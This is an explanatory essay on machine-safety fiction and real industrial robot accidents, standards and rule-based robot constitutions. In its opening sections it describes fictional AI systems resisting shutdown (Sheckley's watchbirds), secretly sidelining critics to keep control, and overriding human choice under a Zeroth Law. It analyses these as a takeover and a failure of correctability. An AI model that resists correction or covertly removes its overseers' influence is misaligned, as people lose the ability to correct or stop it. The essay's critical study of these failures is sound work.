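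The wider definition also makes the birds more violent. By that definition, murder has increased enormously since they began work, so they conclude that mild shocks have failed and start shocking to kill. The University of Sydney's *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley* blames the catastrophe on learning combined with literal-mindedness. The learning does more damage, because a literal-minded machine that couldn't revise its list of what counts as murder would have gone on stopping 70 per cent of murders.

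### The remedy

The government orders a shutdown after the first few hundred complaints, early enough to have worked. But the watchbirds have no central control, and engineers can turn them off only when they come in for weekly repairs. One manufacturer switches off about a quarter of his. The others conclude that because being switched off stops their functions, they must be living organisms and switching them off must be murder, so they stop coming in. Macintyre and Gelsen had both been sure that the machines had no instinct for self-preservation. They were right, but the watchbirds learned to protect themselves anyway because their definition of murder came to include switching them off.

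The watchbirds would wear out in six months to a year if left alone. Gelsen proposes waiting, but people are already starving, and the government representative tells him that refusing the official plan will be treason. The plan is to build Hawks, which are faster and better armoured than watchbirds and learn to hunt them. In their hurry, the engineers leave out any circuits restricting what a Hawk may attack. In the last lines, a Hawk chasing a watchbird discovers other kinds of living organism to kill.

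In a 1981 passage that Aberystwyth University quotes, Asimov says that people have always answered the evils of technology with more technology, such as the chimney for smoke and the shield for the spear. Sheckley doesn't refute this in general, but his Hawks, unlike shields, can decide to attack somebody else. The manufacturers, in a hurry, also gave the Hawks the same freedom to learn unsupervised that had made the watchbirds dangerous.

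### Small harms for the good of humanity

Asimov had already written about machines with this much power, and his heroine, Susan Calvin, approves of them. In "The Evitable Conflict", which *Astounding* published in June 1950 and which closes *I, Robot*, four positronic computers called the Machines plan the world's economy. They have ended war, hunger and unemployment. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, consults Calvin because small things are going wrong. A steel company has produced 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a food plant in China is laying people off.

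Byerley suspects sabotage. Several of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a group that opposes the Machines, and he thinks they are ignoring the Machines' instructions to make them look bad. He wants to outlaw the Society, but Calvin tells him not to bother. The Machines would detect any disobedience and allow for it in their next calculation, she reasons, so they must be making the errors deliberately. Each error has cost an opponent of the Machines a job or some influence, and none has done anyone worse harm.

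Calvin explains this by rewriting the First Law so that no Machine may harm humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. Anyone who weakens the Machines puts humanity at risk, so the Machines must protect themselves, and they do it as gently as they can. They give no explanation, because the truth would hurt people's pride. Byerley objects that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers, "It never had any, really." She says that climate, war and economic forces nobody understood had always decided that future, and that the Machines now understand those forces.

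Her case is serious. People who lived through the Depression and two world wars had little reason to think that anyone was in charge, and an engineer who loses his post has suffered far less than a soldier or a famine victim. The Machines also leave people's minds and hobbies alone, so Underhill would have much preferred them to his humanoids.

But Calvin has no independent evidence that the Machines are right. Nobody can check their reasoning, because people designed only the first in a long series of brains, and each brain helped design a more complicated one. She infers that the errors are deliberate and kind because the First Law makes a Machine incapable of anything else. If a Machine were faulty, or had a slightly wrong idea of what is good for humanity, Byerley would see the same late canal and the same dismissals. The Machines' critics are the people most likely to find the fault,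 and the Machines are secretly removing them from positions of influence even though they have broken no law.

This is a takeover, even if it is benign. Calvin shows at most that people may be better off under it, but she can't show that they could end it if she were wrong. The exception she allows, a small harm to one person to save many, is very close to the one the humanoid offers Underhill.

### The Zeroth Law

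In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov turned Calvin's reading into a rule. The robots Daneel and Giskard adopt it as the Zeroth Law and rank it above the other three, so a robot may hurt a person to protect humanity. Giskard, who can read and adjust minds, lets an enemy of Earth run a device that will make the planet's crust radioactive over about a hundred and fifty years. He believes that people will never settle the rest of the galaxy while they cling to Earth, but the strain of acting without certainty destroys his brain.

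The first Zeroth Law decision in the novels drives billions of people and their descendants from Earth, without their consent, because of a prediction about history. The device belongs to a human enemy, so one could say Giskard merely fails to act, but the new law forbids harmful inaction too. His choice is justified under that law only if the prediction is right.

In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set many thousands of years later, Asimov has the robot Daneel admit that the Zeroth Law worked only in theory. Daneel says that a person is a concrete object, so a robot can estimate an injury to one, but humanity is an abstraction. A robot can tell that a broken arm is worse than a bruise, but it can't compare a crowded, safe Earth with a scattered, adventurous galaxy in the same way, because the answer depends on what people ought to value.

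Daneel wants to join all human beings into a single shared mind, so that humanity becomes one object and a robot can tell when it is hurt. He leaves the choice to a human being, but only one. Daneel would change the whole species to make his rule about protecting humanity workable, much as the humanoids change people's brains to make them happy under robot control.

### Does the argument hold?

Put as premises, the reasoning that these stories share runs roughly as follows:

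1. A machine must prevent harm whenever it can.
2. Almost everything that people do risks some harm.
3. The machine is able to stop people from doing these things.
4. Nothing else, including their own wishes, outweighs preventing harm.
5. Therefore the machine will stop people from doing almost everything.
6. Anyone who weakened the machine or its rule would allow more harm.
7. Therefore the machine will stop them from doing that too.

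The conclusions follow from the premises, so anyone who wants to avoid them has to reject a premise. The second is hard to deny. The third was fantasy in 1947, and it explains why Asimov's single robots seem harmless beside Williamson's millions. Designers choose the first and fourth, and could, for example, have a robot ignore risks below some threshold or let adults run risks that endanger only themselves. The sixth and seventh steps can hold without the fifth, as with Asimov's Machines, which leave daily life alone but still act against anyone who threatens their control.

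The danger could come from a bad goal, from having no limits on the means, or from having no way to correct the machine. Changing one of these at a time in each story helps to tell them apart.

| Story | A better goal | Strict limits on means | A way to correct the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" | If the Directive valued freedom, Aurora could keep her needles, but any other mistake in it would be permanent. | Without force, surgery or lies, the humanoids could only offer their services, and Sledge could reach the relays. | Sledge changes the Directive after his tour of the planet. |
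| "Watchbird" | If only human beings counted as victims, farming and the shutdown could go ahead, but surgery would still stop. | With milder shocks, fewer people would die directly, but the harvest would still fail. | The factories switch the birds off after the first complaints. |
| "The Evitable Conflict" | Nobody can say what to change, because nobody knows what the Machines count as good. | The Machines would have to argue with their critics openly. | Somebody would first have to understand the Machines' reasoning. |

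In the first two stories, the trouble starts with badly specified goals, a problem AI researchers have since studied at length. It becomes a disaster because the machines no longer accept correction. Both makers notice the mistake early enough that they could otherwise have fixed it. Sledge sees what he has done after one voyage, and Gelsen's industry tries to shut its machines down within weeks.

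A way to correct the machine is therefore more useful than a better initial statement of its goal, but it isn't enough. Somebody has to want to use it, and a machine that is allowed to operate on brains can remove that desire. Sledge, in his hospital bed, would not press an off switch even if the humanoids handed him one. The machine also needs a ban on altering or deceiving people, and that ban has to rank above its goal. Sledge's exemption limited how the humanoids could pursue their goal, but it failed because he ranked it below the goal itself.

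The inventor's reason for locking the Directive is still valid. If he could change it when he came to regret it, a general could change it too. In "Little Lost Robot", a government used that kind of access to have half the First Law removed. Williamson and Sheckley show how badly a machine can turn out when nobody can change it, but neither suggests who should be allowed to.

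## How have real robots injured people, and what protects people from them now?

Most of the robots that have killed people in factories were arms or carts that hit someone in their way while repeating a programmed movement, and none had a directive it could misread. In the stories, machines like these are the least frightening kind because people can keep out of their reach. Factory workers often can't, because somebody has to go in when the machine stops working properly.

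### The first deaths

In January 1979 Robert Williams, aged 25, was working at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. An automated system built by a division of Litton stored the plant's castings on high racks and fetched them with one-ton transfer vehicles. According to the Michigan Court of Appeals in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), Williams went into the third level of the racks to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, he was fetching a part himself because the system was too slow, and the robot's arm hit his head. The two accounts also give dates a day apart. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports that the robot kept working and that nobody found him for another half an hour.

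Williams's family argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn workers that it was near. The plant had a lockout system meant to keep the machinery off while anyone was inside. Litton later alleged that Ford had let Williams in without using it and had never sent him to the training Litton provided.

A jury found Litton liable for negligence and awarded the family $10 million. Litton settled for less, without admitting fault, and then tried to recover the money from Ford, but the Michigan Supreme Court refused. Levin (1989), in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, explained that the family had sued Litton for its own fault, and that workers' compensation law shields an employer from claims for reimbursement unless the employer has expressly agreed to pay them. Litton, the manufacturer, therefore bore the cost of the settlement, although Ford owned the plant and decided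 who went into the racks and whether the power was on. In Bester's "Fondly Fahrenheit", by contrast, the makers of the android lose interest once they have sold it.

Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan, died on 4 July 1981 after going to check a faulty robot. Opening the barrier around the robot would have cut the power, but Urada jumped over the barrier, so the power stayed on. He apparently started the robot by accident, and it pinned him against the machine next to it. His colleagues didn't know how to stop it. The robot was only making its programmed movement, and its controls could not detect that a man was in the way.

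The death became public in December, after labour inspectors finished investigating. They concluded that the workers didn't know the machines well enough and that the plant needed stricter precautions. The plant removed the robot and put man-high fences around its other two robots. American headlines described a robot stabbing a worker to death, which made an accident sound like an attack. Many reports also wrongly called Urada the first person killed by a robot.

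### A robot called Robby

Investigators described a third death, on 21 July 1984, much more fully. It happened at a small Michigan company that made castings for the car industry. A 34-year-old operator with fifteen years' experience ran a robot that took a casting out of a machine, dipped it in a tank and put it into a trimming press. The cycle had 27 steps and lasted about a minute. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, report that he had nicknamed the robot "Robby", which sounds the same as Robbie, Asimov's robot nursemaid. They worried that a worker who thinks of a robot as a teammate may pay less attention to the danger.

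The operator went inside the safety rail while the robot was running, probably to blow scrap metal off the floor with an air hose. The back end of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel post. A man at the next machine heard the hose hissing steadily for ten or fifteen minutes, went to look and found him slumped but upright. The robot had stalled partway through its movement but was still pressing on his chest. His colleagues tried several times to back it off with the programmers' hand-held control. The director of manufacturing finally freed the operator with a control borrowed from another robot, but the operator died five days later.

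*Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, states that the medical examiner found no physical signs of crushing. The man's heart had stopped, and his brain had died from lack of oxygen. Fiction writers gave their robots enough strength to bend steel bars and knock down buildings, but this robot killed a man by pushing steadily without releasing him, which left almost no mark.

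The company had bought the robot second-hand and installed the steel post as a safety device, to block the arm if it moved erratically. Nobody had noticed that the post also created a place where the robot could trap someone. The company that removed half of the First Law in "Little Lost Robot" made the same kind of mistake, solving one problem without checking what else the change made possible. CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report* warned other employers about such posts and advised them to use fences with interlocking gates, because rails don't keep out someone who means to go in.

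Sanderson and colleagues compared this death with four in Japan, one of which seems to be Urada's. They found that all five men were experienced and trained, and each went in to fix something he thought was wrong. Each bypassed a safety measure, deliberately or not. In every case the robot hit the man from behind and pushed him against another piece of equipment.

They concluded that the main cause of the Michigan death may have been the operator's behaviour, since his instructors and colleagues had told him not to enter. In 1985, the International Labour Organization similarly attributed most robot accidents to human error, though it also asked designers to build in protection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*.

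The operator was partly to blame, but the rail had gaps of 32 inches at one end and 19 inches at the other, and his colleagues had seen him inside it before. If five experienced men in two countries made much the same mistake, a designer should expect the next worker to make it too. Asimov's comparison of a robot to a knife that needs a hilt supports holding the designer responsible, because knives have hilts even though their users know they are sharp.

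### How many people have robots hurt?

The CDC report called the 1984 death the first documented robot fatality in the United States. The CDC had missed Williams's death in the same state five years earlier, even though the jury's award to his family had made national news. Counting has improved since then, but it still depends heavily on how clerks describe an accident.

Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), produced the most careful count of robot-related deaths at work in the United States. He searched the government's census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read each description to check that a robot had been involved. He found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017, or about 1.6 a year, compared with more than 5,000 deaths from all work injuries in 2017.

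In 32 of the 41 cases, a robot moving under its own power hit the person. Thirty-four of the robots were fixed in place. At least 24 deaths happened during maintenance, and where the description gave details, the worker had usually been clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. In earlier investigations that Layne cites, one man was on top of a robot looking for his tools when the moulding machine started its cycle, and another was pulling debris off a laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed him.

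Layne believes that he missed some deaths. The word "robot" appears in 36 of his 41 descriptions, so he could have missed a case if a clerk wrote "manipulator" instead. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, about 50% more than Layne found, over a shorter period. Much of the difference probably comes from how each count defined a robot. NIOSH's overview *Robotics in the Workplace* (2024) still cited Layne's study after an update in October 2026, so NIOSH has not replaced his figures with a newer national count.

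Injuries are far more common than deaths. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the state's insurance records and had three reviewers read each of 2,399 possible cases. They confirmed 1,076 claims, including one death. About 85 per cent of the claims needed only medical treatment or no more than a week off work, and cuts and bruises were the most common diagnoses. Six workers were permanently unable to work, and their claims made up nearly half of the total cost of $8.3 million.

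Roughly a fifth of these injuries came from overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and a tenth from falls and trips, rather than from a robot hitting someone. In at least 202 cases, the robot had no power. A heavy machine can hurt people without moving, and the workers who install and clean it face the same dangers as other factory workers.

The number of claims in Ohio fell by 51 per cent over the two decades, while robots became more common worldwide. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may partly explain the drop. That is plausible, but their data can't show it because they don't know how many robots Ohio had or how many hours people spent near them. The state also lost many factory jobs over the period, and the last year of the study was 2020, when the pandemic closed plants for weeks. An older Swedish figure accounts for the number of robots,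 though not for the hours people spent near them. According to Sanderson and colleagues, Sweden had about one accident for every 40 robots in 1977.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) covers 77 robot accidents that American employers had to report as severe between 2015 and 2022. Fixed robots mostly cut off fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. A sensor that detects a whole person may therefore miss the hand that needs protection. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing.

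These figures don't show whether robots make work more dangerous overall. A robot that lifts castings all day may prevent back injuries, but studies of injuries caused by robots would not count that benefit. Suresh and colleagues cite German research that linked robots to a 4 per cent fall in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5 per cent fall in disability.

### Fences, locks and stops

The oldest protection is to keep people and moving robots apart. A modern robot cell has a tall fence and a gate with an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when the gate opens. Closing the gate should not restart the robot, because someone may still be inside. A worker has to check that the cell is empty and press a reset button outside the fence.

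An interlock can't help if somebody climbs over the fence, as Urada did, or if a colleague resets the robot without looking. One of the four Japanese deaths happened when a worker started a welding robot while another man was within its reach. Lockout prevents this by having each worker turn off the power and put a personal padlock on the switch before going in. Nobody can turn the power back on until every worker has come out and removed their lock. Layne considers enclosure and lockout the most effective protection against traditional industrial robots.

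Sensors can replace part of the fence. A light curtain sends a row of beams across an opening and stops the robot if anything interrupts one, and a pressure mat stops it when someone steps on the mat. By 1986 NIOSH was funding research on a system that combined a light curtain, a mat and an ultrasonic detector. The robot doesn't need to recognise a human being, as Asimov's robots would, because it stops in the same way for a person, a dog or a dropped box.

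A stop that the safety system triggers in this way is called a protective stop, while a person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button. Engineers also distinguish stops by what happens to the power. The system can cut the power at once and let the brakes stop the arm, bring the arm to a controlled stop and then cut the power, or hold the arm still with the power on. Holding it still lets work resume quickly, but the safety system has to keep checking that the arm isn't moving.

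Every stop takes time, so the sensor has to be far enough away. Safety engineers usually assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. If the sensor and the robot together need half a second to stop all movement, the person covers

1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres

in that time. If the arm could be moving towards the person at 1 metre per second throughout, it covers another half a metre, so the robot must begin to stop while they are at least 1.3 metres apart. Real calculations add a margin for errors in the sensors. Some systems measure this distance continuously, slowing the robot as somebody approaches and stopping it before they can touch.

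Programmers sometimes have to stand beside a robot while it moves, so a fence alone can't protect them. During this work, the standards limit the arm to 250 millimetres per second, about a fifth of walking pace. The programmer also holds a switch that lets the robot move only while it is half pressed. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because frightened people may do either.

Stopping a robot doesn't free someone it has already trapped. In 1984 the robot stalled by itself, and the operator's colleagues lost time trying to make it move away from him. Sanderson and colleagues suggested programming robots to reverse when they meet an obstruction, and one American manufacturer had already developed a system that did so. The international standard requires a way to move the arm without its motors, so that rescuers can push it off a trapped person.

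### How hard may a robot touch someone?

Since the late 2000s manufacturers have sold lighter arms that can work beside people without a fence. These arms may touch someone, so the designer has to limit how hard. Speed counts for more than weight because the energy of a moving object is

*E* = ½*mv*²,

where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. A 10-kilogram arm moving at 1 metre per second carries 5 joules. At 2 metres per second it carries 20 joules, four times as much. Halving the arm's weight would only halve the energy, so slowing a robot is usually the cheapest way to make it safer.

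The same energy does different damage to a thigh and an eye. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits for each part of the body in the specification ISO/TS 15066. They cover force and pressure, since a sharp edge hurts more than a flat pad at the same force. The pressure limits draw on an experiment at the University of Mainz in Germany, where researchers pressed on 100 adult volunteers until it started to hurt. The table gives some of the force limits in newtons. Ten newtons is about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar.

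| Part of the body | Limit when the robot traps or squeezes it | Limit for a brief bump |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | None given, because designers should prevent such contact |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thigh and knee | 220 N | 440 N |

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body part as a weight on a spring. For the chest, it uses a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. When a 10-kilogram arm hits it, both give way a little, and the collision behaves as if a single mass of

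*μ* = (10 × 40) / (10 + 40) = 8 kilograms

had hit a fixed spring. The greatest force is then *v* × √(*μk*), where *k* is the stiffness. At 1 metre per second this comes to about 447 newtons, well over the limit of 280 for a bump. The arm would have to slow to about 0.63 metres per second. If the person has their back to a wall, they can't recoil and the force is higher, which is one reason for the lower limits on trapping.

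Asimov never defined "harm" in the First Law, but these engineers had to. They set a threshold near the start of pain, well below the point of injury. Their definition leaves out hurt feelings and harm through inaction, but an inspector can check it with a force gauge. The threshold also applies when the robot hasn't detected anyone, so someone like Leebig in *The Naked Sun* can't get round it by giving the robot false information. He could still make a gentle arm dangerous by giving it a knife, so the designer has to assess the whole job, including the tool, the load and the nearby equipment.

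ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the whole application in which a factory uses it. The revision added the material from the 2016 specification to Part 2 and specified in more detail how reliable each safety function must be. It also requires attention to cybersecurity, because an intruder who can change a speed limit can remove the protection it gives. The new text uses the term "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots", because an arm that can safely hand someone a sponge may not be safe with a blade.

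Suresh and colleagues use the same wording, which makes one of their results easy to misread. They classify three-quarters of the Ohio claims as collaborative, but they include work in which people and robots shared a task, such as assembly, handling materials and welding. The figure doesn't mean that the light arms sold for use without fences caused three-quarters of the injuries. Manufacturers didn't sell such arms in the early years of the study.

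The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, has no regulation specifically for robots. It applies its general rules and gives guidance in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, which covers collaborative, non-collaborative and mobile robots separately. Suresh and colleagues point out that existing robot standards focus on manufacturing, and that other industries may need their own.

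### Robots that fall over

Most of these protections depend on a robot being safe without power, which is not true of a humanoid robot. An arm bolted to the floor has brakes that hold it when the power goes off. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so if it loses power, it may fall on someone nearby.

Suppose, as a rough example, that a humanoid weighs 60 kilograms and that its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres in a fall. Gravity then supplies

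60 × 9.81 × 0.8 ≈ 470 joules,

more than ninety times the energy of the 10-kilogram arm at 1 metre per second. The ground absorbs much of it if the robot misses everyone, but a person underneath could take a large share. A speed limit on the arms makes no difference to this.

Designers can have the robot crouch or sit down before it switches off, or keep people further away than the robot is tall. Crouching requires working motors and a working computer, and these may be what has failed in an emergency. Keeping people away always works, but it gives up the main attraction of a humanoid, its ability to use rooms, stairs and tools made for people. ISO 10218 doesn't settle these questions, and in 2025 an ISO working group was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. A standard for factories would not cover homes, where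 a robot may encounter a sleeping person or a small child, and the Mainz experiment tested only adults.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Figure AI, an American company, is developing general-purpose humanoid robots for workplaces and homes. Its former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that the company fired him days after he raised the concerns with executives, and that it had rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to reach the market quickly.

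Ngo (2025) reports in *Engineer says he was fired* that Gruendel says he warned that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". Mike Kalil writes in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the complaint, that this claim rests on the force the company's Figure 02 robot produced in tests. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also carries technology news, reports a further allegation that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter of an inch into a steel refrigerator door. Gruendel also alleges that the company "gutted" a safety plan after showing it to investors.

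The company says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims are "falsehoods", which it will fight in court. Gruendel says the company told him at the time that the reason was a "change in business direction". No court had yet tested either account when the suit became news in November 2025.

A machine strong enough to lift heavy boxes can probably break bones, just as a car can. The claim about skulls therefore tells a buyer little unless the buyer also knows what keeps the robot from using that strength near someone's head. The allegation about the safety plan is more serious, if true, because it concerns those protections. Asimov expected a robot company to fear the public too much to take such risks. Ngo reports that investors had valued Figure AI at $39 billion two months before the lawsuit, about fifteen times its value in early 2024. But a valuation that high also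 gives a company a strong reason to have a product ready soon.

### When an AI model chooses the movements

The robots in the early accidents repeated fixed programs, so an engineer could at least mark their full range of movement on the floor. General AI models can now look at a scene, take an instruction in ordinary language and choose the movements themselves. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines, succeeding 96 per cent of the time. Even models not made for robots can do some of this. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested such models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

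These success rates measure whether the robot finished its task, but a robot can drop a part without hurting anyone or finish the job after hitting somebody. Engineers can put the speed, force and distance limits in a separate safety controller that overrides the AI model. Industrial practice separates the safeguard from the intelligence, which Asimov put in the same brain, so that a mistake by one doesn't disable the other. This is harder with walking robots, because halting one in mid-step may make it fall.

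A robot with a 96 per cent success rate fails once in every 25 attempts. If it can't recover by itself, somebody has to walk up to it, clear the dropped part and restart it. More than half of the deaths in Layne's study happened while people were doing maintenance of this kind.

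## Have written rules of conduct been tried on real robots, and do they work?

Engineers have given real robots written rules of conduct, some adapted from Asimov's Laws. The rules make a robot less likely to choose a dangerous task, but it still chooses some, and the rules don't control how its arm moves once it has started. For decades nobody could test such rules because no machine could read them, so the engineers who first took the Laws seriously had to work out on paper what a robot would need in order to obey them.

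### What a designer would have to add

Clarke catalogued the ways the Laws go wrong in articles of 1993–94, and he also tried to complete them. He noticed that Asimov's robots obey several laws that Asimov never wrote down, so he drafted them. For example, George Weston claims that Robbie would stop working before his First Law failed, which requires something inside the robot that keeps checking the Laws. Clarke turned this into a "Meta-Law", under which a robot may not act unless its actions are subject to the Laws. His "Procreation Law" forbids a robot to help design or build another robot that lacks them. He also added a duty to carry out programmed work without waiting for orders, and rules for robots that supervise other robots.

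Asimov counted 61 words in his Laws and was glad they were ambiguous, because the ambiguity gave him plots. Clarke's set is longer, and he expected the extra laws to create new problems. He also doubted that anyone could write a version fit for engineering, because the rules would have to come from ethics and politics, which he thought would probably produce "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program. He saw more promise in using the Laws as guidelines for the people who design and maintain machines.

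Clarke also worried about changing the rules later. Human values shift over time, and if a machine's values are spread throughout its design, a later generation can't simply replace them.

### A planner that cleans up after itself

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, focused on a small part of the First Law that a program of the time could follow. They worked on planners, programs that search for a series of actions leading to a goal. An ordinary planner accepts any series that reaches the goal. In one of their examples, a road robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves its steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a program frees up disk space by deleting documents that nobody has backed up.

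Their main tool, "dont-disturb", names a condition that the planner must not spoil. Let the condition *C* be that each document is either on a backup tape or still on the disk. Let *W*₀ be the state of the world at the start and *W*ⱼ its state after step *j*. A plan of *n* steps satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if

every instance of *C* that is true in *W*₀ is also true in *W*₁, *W*₂, …, *W*ₙ.

A document that had already vanished at the start doesn't count, since the planner only has to avoid making things worse. Before adding a step, such as deleting a file, the planner compares the step's effects with the condition. If they clash, it has four options:

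1. **Disavow.** The supposed damage was already there at the start, so the step is harmless.
2. **Confront.** The damage happens only in certain circumstances, so the planner arranges for different ones.
3. **Evade.** The planner satisfies the condition another way, here by copying the file to tape.
4. **Refuse.** The planner drops the step and looks for another route to the goal.

For a file that exists and has no backup, the first two options fail, so the planner must copy it or leave it alone.

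A weaker tool, "restore", lets the planner violate a condition temporarily if it restores it by the end. For example, a program may decompress old mail to search it, then compress it again. Weld and Etzioni ranked dont-disturb above a person's orders and restore below them, so the planner will carry out an order even if the only way to do so leaves a condition unrestored.

Checking a step takes little computation. If the step has *e* effects and the condition has *c* parts, the time grows with *e* × *c*, so 10 effects and 20 parts take roughly 200 comparisons. Searching for a plan can take far longer. Ruling out dangerous steps sometimes shortens the search, but it can also make the planner search much deeper, and in some cases the planner never stops.

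The larger drawback is that the planner must know the starting state completely, its actions must have fully predictable effects, and nothing else may change the world. Under these assumptions, a weight never falls by itself and nobody walks into the room, so Susan Calvin's loophole in "Little Lost Robot" can't arise. Someone also has to list the conditions, and the road robot will leave its oil slick unless a clear road is on the list. Both tools cover only damage the machine does itself, much like the shortened First Law at Hyper Base. Weld and Etzioni asked when a machine should stop a person from harming herself, but they offered only a partial answer.

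### Laws for the people in charge

In 2009 the roboticist Robin Murphy and David Woods of Ohio State University argued that Asimov was wrong to assign the duties to the robot. A robot is a product, so its maker or owner is legally responsible when it hurts somebody. Robots of the time also couldn't reliably recognise a human being. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, Murphy recalls a researcher telling the press that a robot met the First Law because it avoided people, when it was only avoiding sources of heat.

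Murphy and Woods proposed three replacements:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and those working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people "as appropriate for their roles".
3. A robot must have enough independence to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly.

Murphy and Woods wanted robots to carry recorders, as aircraft do, and to do something sensible when they lose their radio signal. Their second law addresses a problem that George Ten failed to solve in Asimov's story, whether a robot must obey a child or a criminal. Under this law, a robot can ignore a hacker and ask a junior employee to get a superior's approval. An employer can write down who has which role, so nobody has to decide who is most fit to be human.

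None of this is precise enough to program, and people could disagree about which standards are the "highest". But the first law fits the factory deaths better than Asimov's does. The robot that pinned a Michigan operator to a post in 1984 couldn't have obeyed any law, but the company could have closed the gaps in the rail.

### Robots that can read

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, quote what roboticists said in 2009 about building Asimov's Laws into robots: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, have removed that obstacle. An engineer can write a rule in the prompt, the text given to the model, and ask the model whether an action would break the rule. A robot constitution is a written set of such rules for the AI model that chooses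 a robot's actions.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried a written set of rules, called a constitution, on wheeled robots with a single arm. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 53 of these robots made about 77,000 attempts at simple tasks in four office buildings over seven months, to collect training data. When a robot reached a table, one AI model described the camera image. A language model with the constitution in its prompt then suggested tasks. The constitution contained reworded versions of Asimov's Laws, rules against handling sharp objects or involving people and animals, and reminders of the robot's limits. In a second pass, the language model checked each suggestion against the rules and either rejected the task or assigned it to the robot or to a person operating it remotely.

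In a sample of 259 suggested tasks, the researchers judged 31 unsuitable. The second pass rejected 17 of these (55 per cent), along with 28 suitable ones. The 14 unsuitable tasks it missed were all meant for remote control, and the human operators refused to do them.

The researchers then set up five harder scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals, and removed the constitution from one or both stages. The table shows how many of the suggested tasks were safe and feasible.

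| How the model suggested tasks | Before any check | After a check against the constitution |
|---|---|---|
| With a prompt designed to produce unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 | 13 of 15 |
| With no rules | 9 of 50 | 8 of 14 |
| With the constitution | 35 of 50 | 25 of 30 |

So the rules do work, in that they change what a robot sets out to do. The effect is much too large to be luck, even with only five scenes. But with the constitution at both stages, one task in six was still unsuitable. The rules also cover only the choice of task, so a robot can follow a safe instruction such as "Wipe the counter" and still injure someone with its elbow.

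### Scoring the Three Laws

Testing hundreds of constitutions this way would take years and might hurt someone, so Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV Benchmark, a test that uses text and images. Many of its cases start with ordinary pictures from cameras on robots or on people's heads. An AI model suggests a change, such as putting a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator edits the picture to match. The model then generates a job for the robot and a set of instructions, some sensible and some not. For example, an instruction to pick up the chainsaw and cut off a table leg may be suitable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler.

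Other cases come from the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals, which record about 500,000 injuries a year. One record describes a 19-year-old who grabbed a hot flat iron. The researchers had a model turn records from 2023 into scenes with actions that would raise or lower the risk. In one scene, a school caretaker has just mopped the hallway and the pupils are about to change classes. The caretaker can put up "Wet Floor" signs or leave without doing so. These everyday injuries involve no robots, so the scenes test whether a model can foresee harm, which a robot would need to do to obey the inaction clause.

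The model labels each instruction as undesirable or not. If the model has a constitution, it instead labels whether the instruction violates that constitution. Its score is the share of its labels that match those of human raters, and guessing scores about 50 per cent.

The same process also produces new constitutions. Each imagined accident leads to a rule that would prevent it, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. A program goes through thousands of these rules and keeps only those that add something and raise no ethical problem. A model can then amend a rule by inventing a case where it fails and rewriting it to cover that case, up to ten times.

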